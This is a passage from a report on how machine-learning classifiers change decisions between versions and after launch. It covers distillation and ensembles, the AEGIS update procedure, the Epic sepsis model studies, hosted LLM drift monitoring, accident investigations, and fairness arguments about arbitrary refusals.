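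To find causes, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' written reasoning for thousands of regressions in the Gemini Flash line. It attributed 31% of the regressions with UMBRELA to fixation on a single keyword or detail. With EXAM, it attributed 33% to an overly strict standard and 18% to a final score that contradicted the model's own reasoning. These percentages are tentative because the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under test.

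### What the remedies cost

A developer can train the new model to match the old one's outputs, a method called distillation. With ordinary distillation, the new model also learns the old model's errors. Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which penalizes differences between the models' outputs more heavily on training images that the old model classified correctly.

The comparison of the method with others used the same network design, trained twice on ImageNet. The table's figure for the share of old errors corrected is derived from the other reported figures.

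| Method | Old model's error | New model's error | Negative flips | Old errors corrected | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 30.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% | 6.6% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.2% | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 12 million |
| Ensembles for both versions | 26.1% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 187 million |

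Focal distillation avoided about 64% of the negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Simply giving more weight to images that the old model got right had little effect here, and it made negative flips more common on a collection of wildlife photographs. Ensembles had the fewest negative flips and the highest accuracy, but they need about 16 times as many parameters, and the old version must also have been an ensemble.

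Several methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model. A developer can train a single network to imitate the ensemble, or pick the member closest to its average answer. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead averages the weights of several new models into one, and reports that this reduces negative flips as much as an ensemble does. The developer still has to train all the members.

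Selective fallback leaves the new model unchanged and sends the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested it on three combinations of model update and task, sending 10% of cases to the old version. For Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, selecting cases by the new model's confidence caught 40% of the broken answers. For Llama 3.1 on short programs, selecting them by comparing the two versions caught 31%, but fallback also lost correct answers from the new model, and accuracy did not change.

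The only clear gain was for Gemma 2 on HumanEval, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. Fallback repaired five of the 17 broken answers, so it must have lost two correct ones. Sheng and Lu chose the signal after seeing the results, so the gain shows only that fallback can work. Fallback also depends on keeping the old version, which a company that rents a hosted model may be unable to do.

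Distillation has the strongest evidence of a good trade-off between benefits and drawbacks when the old model is a single network. An organization with the resources to use ensembles from the start gets both fewer negative flips and higher accuracy.

### When stability preserves old errors

An applicant whom the old model wrongly declines benefits only if the decision changes, so any method that makes changes rarer may keep her out. The results above partly support this objection. Focal distillation reduced negative flips by 4.1 percentage points and corrections by 4.3. In three of the nine combinations that Cormier and colleagues tested, their simple method lowered the ratio of improvements to new errors. With random forests on a Twitter dataset, the ratio fell from 1.35 to 1.15.

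Both groups of researchers anticipated the problem and designed their methods to follow the old model mainly where it was right, but this only partly solves it. Focal distillation still gives some weight to imitating the old model's errors, and the weakened targets in the other method make errors slower to correct. Both methods also need labels to identify the errors. The lender has no outcome for an applicant it wrongly declined, so her case can't appear among the old model's mistakes.

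The lost corrections mattered little in Yan's experiment. Both networks had the same design and training images, so the second had no new information. Nearly all the changes replaced old errors with new ones, so it was sensible to prevent them. After a change such as the new rule on payment holidays, many of the changed decisions would be real corrections, and the lender should weaken or remove the pull towards the old model. Too strong a pull is harmful even without such a change. On one of Cormier's datasets, accuracy fell sharply once the old score made up more than 80% of the target.

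Using an ensemble is the most direct answer to the objection, because training one doesn't involve the old model. If the population changes, an ensemble trained on new data can change its decisions as freely as a single model can.

### AEGIS, a procedure for approving medical updates

A hospital needs a rule for deciding whether an updated model may replace the one in use. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers agree on permitted changes in advance, but its guidance doesn't specify the thresholds. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) proposes a procedure that decides automatically, by testing each candidate on a fixed set of patients and applying checks in sequence. The table gives the main settings for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom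 the model correctly clears.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first model's, or specificity below 0.60 | Refer to clinicians |
| Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 | Approve conditionally |
| None of these | Approve |

The drift score summarizes how many of 34 features have a different distribution in the newest patients. A score above 0.90 can trigger a separate alarm about the model already in use. The procedure can therefore reject a candidate and raise the alarm at the same time, leaving the hospital with no safe replacement for a model that may be failing.

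Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds of training and assessment. The procedure approved the first six models, which used patients from one hospital. They then constructed problems to trigger the other decisions. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, a drop in sensitivity from 0.723 to 0.702 led to referral, and 25,000 corrupted records led to rejection with an alarm. They state that this verifies the procedure's logic but does not show that it would detect unplanned failures.

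Some of the approvals are questionable. Right after referring the model with a sensitivity of 0.702, the procedure approved one with 0.697. That round included 100 records with extreme values, which triggered the alarm. The paper's comparison shows that without the alarm component, the remaining checks would have referred this model too. Afdideh and colleagues reason that a risk to the current model strengthens the case for replacing it. But the replacement had passed only on the fixed test set, which gives little evidence of how it would perform on the unusual patients who caused the alarm. The next approved model had a specificity of 0.856, compared with 0.933 for the first, so false positives among patients without sepsis had risen from 6.7% to 14.4%. The comparison with the first model did not catch this because it covers only sensitivity.

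A test on real differences between two hospitals was more informative about the drift score. With batches of 100 patients, the score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the 0.30 threshold. With batches of 500, it always reached the threshold and never gave a false alarm. A small hospital could therefore wait a long time for a warning. Like other detectors that compare only features, the score can't detect concept drift.

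In a second trial, with a model that outlines brain tumors on scans, a candidate had to match the last approved model's overlap with expert outlines on the fixed test set. After one model reached 0.742, the procedure rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Meanwhile, scores on incoming scans rose from 0.892 to as high as 0.931, but the later scans may have been easier. A hospital would have to run the approved model on the same new scans to find out whether the rejections protected patients or kept an outdated model in use.

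AEGIS compares totals, so it could approve an update that finds more sepsis cases overall but misses patients the old model would have caught. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that a model's aggregate performance can stay the same while the cases it is uncertain about change. A limit on negative flips would be easy to add, because AEGIS already tests every model on the same fixed set of patients.

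## Observations of systems in use and accident investigations

Once a classifier is in use, researchers can compare its predictions with what later happened, and investigators can reconstruct individual failures. This evidence covers conditions that experiments leave out, such as overworked nurses and cameras in bad light. But nobody controls these conditions, so several causes could often explain the same result.

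### A sepsis model at one hospital

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis. It scores each hospital patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when a score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), of which only 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. Of those 843 patients, 183 did not get antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

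Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Billing codes also don't show when during a hospital stay the sepsis began, so they can't be used to distinguish early warnings from late ones.

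The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when the counted predictions were made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, which found an AUC of 0.87 when it counted predictions from every stage of a patient's stay. Many of those predictions came too late to help. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a patient's score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, counting that score credits the model with detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

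### A new hospital or an aging model

A model transfers poorly if it does worse at a new hospital than at the ones that supplied its training data, and it decays if it gets worse at the same hospital over time. Local training before launch can help with poor transfer, while decay calls for repeated checks after launch.

The Michigan result can't be used to separate the two. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The Michigan patients were treated at a different hospital three to six years later, and the researchers used a different definition of sepsis.

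Comparing hospitals over the same period gives better evidence about transfer. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These features tend to occur together, so nine hospitals are too few to show which one matters most.

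Other results vary just as widely. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools combined data on about 920,000 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with almost none of the variation between results explained by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier external tests, so the model did no better than guessing in at least one of them. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will do at any one hospital.

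Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all done this local training. The table shows results at the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test. The last column gives the cases the test excluded because the patient developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score for such patients.

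| Health system | AUC | Score threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The left-out cases matter to a hospital even though they don't affect the AUC. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

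The four results still differed after local training, so a mismatch between the training data and the hospital can't be the whole explanation. The mix of patients probably matters too. Half of all visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, compared with nearly a day at Michigan and more than a day in Oregon. People with minor complaints are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, so including more of them raises the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found this effect within one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The second version had an AUC of 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the prediction is harder and more useful,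 the AUC was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model's performance declined over time. They trained the model on patients from early 2023, left it unchanged, and calculated its AUC for each week from mid-March through August 2024. They detected no decline. This is good evidence that performance was stable for those five and a half months, but it doesn't rule out a decline between the training period and the start of the test, or a faster decline during an epidemic.

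Changing the definition of sepsis affected the AUC more than five months of use did. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. That range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems in the table. A hospital that changed its definition between two checks could easily mistake the difference for a decline in the model's performance.

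The second version seems better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues kept the old model running in the background on the same patients, and the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about half the new model's share. The comparison slightly favors the new model because only its alerts reached the staff and could influence who was tested and treated. Even so, if every score over the threshold counted as an alert, the hospitals would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

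### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The mix of patients at many hospitals changed abruptly in the first months of COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of the sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily totals for all 24 hospitals, with at most one alert per patient per day.

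| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Wong, Cao and colleagues say that hospitals canceling routine surgery can explain the rise from 9% to 21%, because it left sicker patients on the wards. But that can't account for the whole increase in the number of alerts. If everyone who would have triggered an alert before the pandemic had stayed and only healthier patients had left, there would still have been about 953 alerts a day. The other 410 or so must have come from new patients who were sicker or who had features that the model scored highly.

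The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, and many of the flagged patients may have been seriously ill. Even a correct alert can be unhelpful if it triggers a procedure designed for bacterial infections, and nurses have limited time to respond. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, about three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that they were receiving too many.

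### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A hospital uses sepsis alerts to change what happens to patients. If the alerts succeed, they also change the records from which the next model will learn:

1. The model flags a patient.
2. A doctor gives antibiotics earlier than she otherwise would have.
3. The patient recovers without organ damage.
4. The hospital's records now contain someone with clear warning signs and a good outcome.
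5. A model trained on those records gives the next such patient a lower score.

The feedback loop can also make the next model's scores too high. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, so a false alarm may be recorded as a true case of sepsis if the patient also has organ dysfunction for some other reason. Whether the scores become too high or too low therefore depends partly on how the hospital defines the outcome.

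In a small simulation of the first kind of loop, a hospital has 1,000 patients a year with a certain combination of fever and low blood pressure. Early treatment reduces the share who deteriorate from 40% to 10%. The model flags these patients if it estimates their risk at more than 20%, and doctors give early treatment to everyone it flags. The hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records.

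| Year | Model's estimate of the risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 400 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 100 |

Every model in the table fits its training data perfectly, but every second model produces no alert for patients who need it. Ordinary monitoring would make this worse. In year 2, the model predicts 400 deteriorations but only 100 occur, so a calibration check would show that it greatly overestimates risk. It does so only because its alerts help prevent deteriorations. Recalibrating the model would lower the estimate to 10% and stop the alerts.

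Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes what it predicts. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data collected while it was in use produces the same model. The example above has no stable model, because an estimate of 40% leads to a rate of 10%, and an estimate of 10% leads to a rate of 40%.

A stable model can exist if people respond more gradually. Suppose that doctors see the estimated risk r instead of a yes-or-no alert, and treat a share 2r of these patients early. The next estimate is then

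0.40 − 0.30 × 2r = 0.40 − 0.60r

Starting from 40%, yearly retraining gives estimates of 16%, 30%, 22% and so on, getting closer to 25% each time. At 25%, the model predicts the rate that its own use produces. If doctors respond twice as strongly, treating a share of patients equal to four times the predicted rate, up to 100%, the estimates end up alternating between 10% and 28%. The estimates settle only if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions.

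A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. When the model predicts a 25% risk, doctors treat half of the patients early and 250 deteriorate. If they treated everyone early, only 100 would. A hospital that judged the model by its calibration would find nothing wrong, despite these 150 avoidable cases a year.

The simulation exaggerates the swings, because hospitals usually keep older records in the training file and doctors don't rely on one score. Evidence from real hospitals is limited. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the second version replaced the first, which suggests that the new alerts had little effect on who counted as a case. But the old alerts had already influenced doctors, so we can't tell from this comparison how the records would have looked without any model. The same researchers describe changes in clinicians' behavior after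 launch as a widely recognized problem with no standard solution.

A model is easiest to test before launch, when its scores can't yet change the outcomes it predicts. Mass General Brigham hid the model's scores from clinicians during the test so that they could not affect treatment. Once a hospital relies on the alerts, it would have to withhold some at random to learn what happens without them. Such an experiment costs the lender money, but in a hospital it would put patients' health at risk. The prison tool RisCanvi is also hard to test in use, because a high rating may delay an inmate's release, leaving no chance to see whether the rating was right.

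### Hosted models that change under a fixed name

A hospital that runs its own model knows when it replaces that model, but a company that rents a language model over the internet may not know of a change, because the supplier can change the hardware, the software or the model itself under the same name. Comparing named versions case by case doesn't help if the supplier doesn't announce a new version.

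In an early study of this problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tracked the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behavior, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). A change in formatting can change decisions even if the model's judgment is as good as before. For example, if a lender's program reads the first word of a reply to find "approve" or "decline", it will break when the model starts giving its reasons first.

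Those models are now old, but the problem is not. Leshin and colleagues built a system called Stability Monitor that detects changes without access to the model itself. Every few hours it sends a fixed set of prompts to a hosted model, 800 short requests in total, and converts each reply into a list of numbers. These lists form a fingerprint. The system then compares the new fingerprint with a stored baseline using a measure called energy distance:

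2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

As in the rewording tests, the subtraction removes run-to-run variation. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p before a change and q after it, the result is 2(p − q)².

The system tests whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the old and new replies together many times and checking how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. It adds up this evidence over successive fingerprints. When the total passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

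In controlled tests, the researchers took a fingerprint every hour and changed one thing about a model they hosted themselves. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed format at the next fingerprint. A small reduction in the temperature setting, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect, which would be more than two days at one fingerprint every three hours.

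They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a model developed by Moonshot and also hosted by other companies. In November 2025, the system detected a change in nearly every fingerprint from one of these companies, DeepInfra, and in none from Moonshot's own service. In December it flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The model's behavior could therefore differ between providers and change over time, even under the same name.

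The study doesn't show how much these differences affect decisions. A fingerprint can change because the wording of replies shifts slightly, with no effect on who gets a loan. Leshin and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell a series of changes from a service that always varies, for instance because it sends requests to different machines. Users need to know which is happening, because voting over several replies can reduce constant variation, but a real change is a reason to test the model again. Three of the four researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service, so an independent replication would be useful.

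*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used a cruder measure of change, the length of a model's answers. Of 40 models that should have stayed fixed, it found that only eight kept a stable answer length. For example, the answers of one dated GPT-4 version became about 4% shorter each month for more than six months. The other 32 models did not necessarily change, because a model failed the test if its trend was 1% a month or more, even when the trend could have been chance, as it could for Mistral 7B (1.7%, with a standard error of 1.4). The analysis adjusted for the length of the prompt and whether it was in English, but users may also have started asking different kinds of questions. Some of the steepest declines were in models with publicly available weights, which are unlikely to have changed.

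### The Uber test vehicle

Accident investigations are the best sources on how a wrong classification leads to harm, which a measured error rate doesn't show. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

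Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the SUV's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the system classified her as a vehicle. The system then changed its classification several times and did not predict that she would cross the SUV's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the system recognized a bicycle moving into the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to brake safely. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 meters in 5.6 seconds and about 24 meters in 1.2 seconds.

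The changes of class were classifier errors of the kind measured in the experiments on neighboring video frames. *Blind Spot*, an account of the NTSB's analysis, explains that they were so harmful because the rest of the system reset its tracking each time the class changed. A program needs at least two positions of the same object to estimate its speed and direction. After each change, the system treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier positions, so it didn't detect that she was walking into its lane. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted a collision with something moving across the road, whether it classified her as a car, a bicycle or "other".

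The NTSB also found that the design of Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to *Blind Spot*, the model used closeness to a crosswalk to recognize people in the road, and Herzberg was crossing about 360 feet from the nearest one. She was an edge case in Koopman's sense, even though people cross roads outside crosswalks every day.

Several people could have prevented the death despite the software's flaws. Police determined that the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show during the drive. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one five months before the crash, and that its Arizona test program had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Afterwards, Uber went back to two operators and enabled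 automatic emergency stops.

The investigation can show that these conditions were present and how they combined, but not how much each contributed, because there was only one crash. For example, a second operator might have been watching the road or been equally distracted.

### Waymo's gates and chains

Investigators of a fatal crash can study logs in detail, but records of smaller accidents are often vaguer and may not show whether a classifier failed. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after some of them had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a filing to the US road safety regulator, the company attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, without specifying which. The field for the cause contains only the code for "not reported".

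More training images of chains might help if the vehicle didn't recognize a chain across a driveway, but not if it recognized the chain and drove on because the planning software treated it as passable. Waymo's later recalls show that the second kind of failure occurs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns vehicles that could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns vehicles that prioritized not blocking other traffic when they should have stayed still for a school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about freeway construction zones, Waymo again leaves open whether the vehicles failed to recognize the zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards.

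Human decisions determined how long the flaw lasted. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness when the regulator opened an investigation in May 2024 over reports of such collisions. Waymo released improved software that November and had installed it in every vehicle by December 26. The recall came more than four months later and required no further repairs, because the company owns the vehicles and had already updated them.

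The filing lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The failure rate can't be calculated because the filing doesn't include the number of gates and chains the vehicles encountered. If they encountered 10,000, they hit about one in 600, and if they encountered a million, about one in 60,000. Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but readers can't check this without the number of encounters before and after the change. The list could also be incomplete, since it contains only collisions that somebody recorded and reported.

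### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, police officers drew their guns on a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. A camera system called Omnilert had flagged him as possibly carrying a gun, but he was holding a bag of chips.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the classifier's mistaken alert arrived at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, the officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23.

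The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, although only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the image, which could hide the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had been trained before the system went into use, because the school district had no attendance records.

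The cause of the classifier's own error is less clear. The inspector general found that Omnilert had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag itself. A company spokesperson had said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Both explanations could be true, but neither comes from an experiment. The company could test them by running the classifier on the same image with the hand moved or the bag less brightly lit.

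The student's family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only the moving object, not a person's race or gender. That is weak evidence, since a system can raise more false alarms about one group without using race as an input, for example if it works less well on dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alarm rates across groups would be a better test.

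The school system has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. The classifier monitors thousands of cameras all day and guns are very rare, so even a tiny error rate per image produces far more false alarms than real ones. The low percentage therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is unusually bad at recognizing guns. The alerts also can't show how many guns the system missed, because a missed gun generates no alert.

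### Who checks a model after launch

Suppliers' counts of how many customers have installed a model give little indication of how many check it. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals.

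Published evaluations cover only a small share of users. The four health systems in the 2026 validation include nine hospitals, about 1% of the 731. Other hospitals may check the model without publishing the results, so the share that monitor it could be higher. Most of what outsiders know about the model's accuracy therefore comes from hospitals with research staff, which may also be better at adjusting it.

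An internal validation before launch can't detect later changes, so it would not count as monitoring. Monitoring can start with a daily count of alerts, which requires no outcome data and would have revealed the jump during COVID-19 within weeks. Measuring accuracy takes more work, since staff have to define sepsis, wait for the outcome and decide how to count patients whose care the alert may have changed. To find out whether the model has become inconsistent about particular patients, staff would need to save each score with the model version that produced it.

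Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to act on the results, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not publish the count that confirmed the nurses' reports until November 2021.

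## Legal, ethical and survey work on inconsistent decisions

An experiment can show that a classifier rejected an applicant because of a random seed or a tiny difference in her file. This does not settle whether the rejection wronged her, which depends partly on what she is complaining about.

The lender's first model approved applicant A and declined applicant B, whose tenure was only slightly shorter. If B would have repaid, she can complain that the lender was wrong about her, whether or not A had applied. She can also complain that the lender treated her worse than an almost identical applicant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature includes both non-comparative complaints, like B's first, and comparative ones, like her second. The two call for different remedies, because declining A as well would resolve the comparative complaint but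 still leave B without a loan.

A has a complaint of her own once the lender retrains and she loses her loan, although nothing about her has changed.

### When a small difference should count

*When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) begins with two neighbors, Alex and Barbara, whom the police arrest on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. A real risk tool from Ohio gives each of them two points for being unemployed and adds a point for a move in the past six months. Alex moved into her home seven months ago and Barbara moved into hers a month later, so only Barbara gets the extra point. Her three points make her medium risk, and Alex's two make her low risk. Under a California law that voters blocked before it took effect, Alex would generally have gone home, while a court could have detained Barbara.

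Two cutoffs together produce this result, one at six months and one between the risk classes. If both women had jobs, Barbara's recent move would give her one point, and she would be low risk like Alex.

Bambauer and colleagues recognize that some of these jumps reflect real differences, so they don't conclude that every jump is unfair. Americans generally become eligible for Medicare at 65, so a poor 64-year-old without insurance may be a much worse credit risk than a 65-year-old with the same income. A lender that smoothed this jump out of its model would make its predictions worse. But if a jump comes from overfitting, the developer should remove it.

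Jumps are hard to judge when they improve accuracy a little but seem out of proportion. Bambauer and colleagues give two reasons to dislike them. One is that people generally expect similar treatment in similar circumstances. The other is that a model that makes very fine distinctions can leave people unsure which of their choices will count. For example, someone who knows that one visit to a massage parlor might lower her credit limit may become guarded about ordinary decisions.

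It is also hard to say which differences are small. In the paper's household income figures, moving from $20,000 to $30,000 takes a household from the 14th percentile to the 23rd, while moving from $200,000 to $300,000 takes it only from the 91st to the 96th. The second change is ten times larger in dollars but spans fewer percentiles. Yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant uses a Mac or a PC, have no scale, so somebody has to judge each one individually.

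They advise searching for jumps, simulating the removal of each one, and checking how many errors this adds and who bears them. This would be useful for a feature like the payment holiday. It doesn't help with A and B, because the lender's score has no jump between them. A difference of 0.02 in tenure changes the score by only 0.008, but the decisions differ because the threshold lies between the two scores.

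### The argument that one arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) defend the lender by considering different meanings of "arbitrary" and arguing that arbitrariness itself doesn't wrong the applicant under any of them.

If calling a lender's decision arbitrary means that it was unpredictable, an applicant may have a claim when the lender announced its criteria and she relied on them, but the wrong is then a broken commitment. If it means that the decision followed no rule, it is rarely true of an algorithm, which applies its rule every time. The most plausible meaning is that the decision was unreasonable because the lender used a tool that serves the lender's goals badly. This is an odd complaint for an applicant to make, because a lender that turns away good borrowers loses its own money and has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently.

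Creel and Hellman argue that people are alike or different only relative to a purpose. A short woman and a tall man may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball. If A and B would both repay, they are alike for the lender's purpose, and a tool that separates them does its job less well than it could. On this view, B's complaint that the lender should at least treat like cases alike is the same as the complaint about inefficiency.

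The argument is even stronger against A. The two models in her case are equally accurate, so keeping the old one wouldn't have served the lender's interests any better.

Creel and Hellman accept several exceptions. An employer that rejects someone because of her race wrongs her even if race helps it predict performance. Criminal courts owe defendants accuracy because of what is at stake. By the same reasoning, a hospital owes its patients more than a lender owes its applicants, because a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest. A diagnosis that depends on a random seed is therefore a problem even if average accuracy is excellent.

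A better objection than inefficiency is that the lender can't justify its choice to the applicant it rejected. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, attribute this concern to a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas. If another equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, the lender has more reason to explain why it didn't use that model, and it can't answer that its own model is the most accurate.

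Creel and Hellman could reply that people often regard lotteries as fair, even though the losers get no personal reason either. But participants in a lottery know that it is one. A refusal letter that gives A's short tenure as the reason suggests that her file was too weak, when an equally good model had rated it strong enough. The lender may not have wronged A by using the second model, but it would mislead her if it presented the result as a settled fact about her.

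Even if nobody is wronged, the lender has reasons to reduce the instability. Nobody benefited when A lost the loan, and some remedies, such as a vote among models, are inexpensive.

### One model everywhere

Creel and Hellman think the moral problem begins when many institutions make the same mistake about the same person. They use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a decision system that imposes uniform judgments across a whole sector. Being refused a loan by every lender is worse than being refused by one because it closes off part of a person's life.

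Suppose A and C would both repay, and each applies to ten lenders. The first model approves A and declines C, while the retrained model does the reverse.

| Arrangement | A's approvals | C's approvals | Wrong refusals | Chance that C is refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten lenders use the first model | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Five lenders use each model | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0% |
| Each lender picks a model at random for each applicant | 5 on average | 5 on average | 10 on average | 0.1% |

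The first arrangement is perfectly consistent, so C gets the same wrong answer from every lender. The other two arrangements are no more accurate, but they spread the errors so that both applicants can almost certainly borrow from at least one lender.

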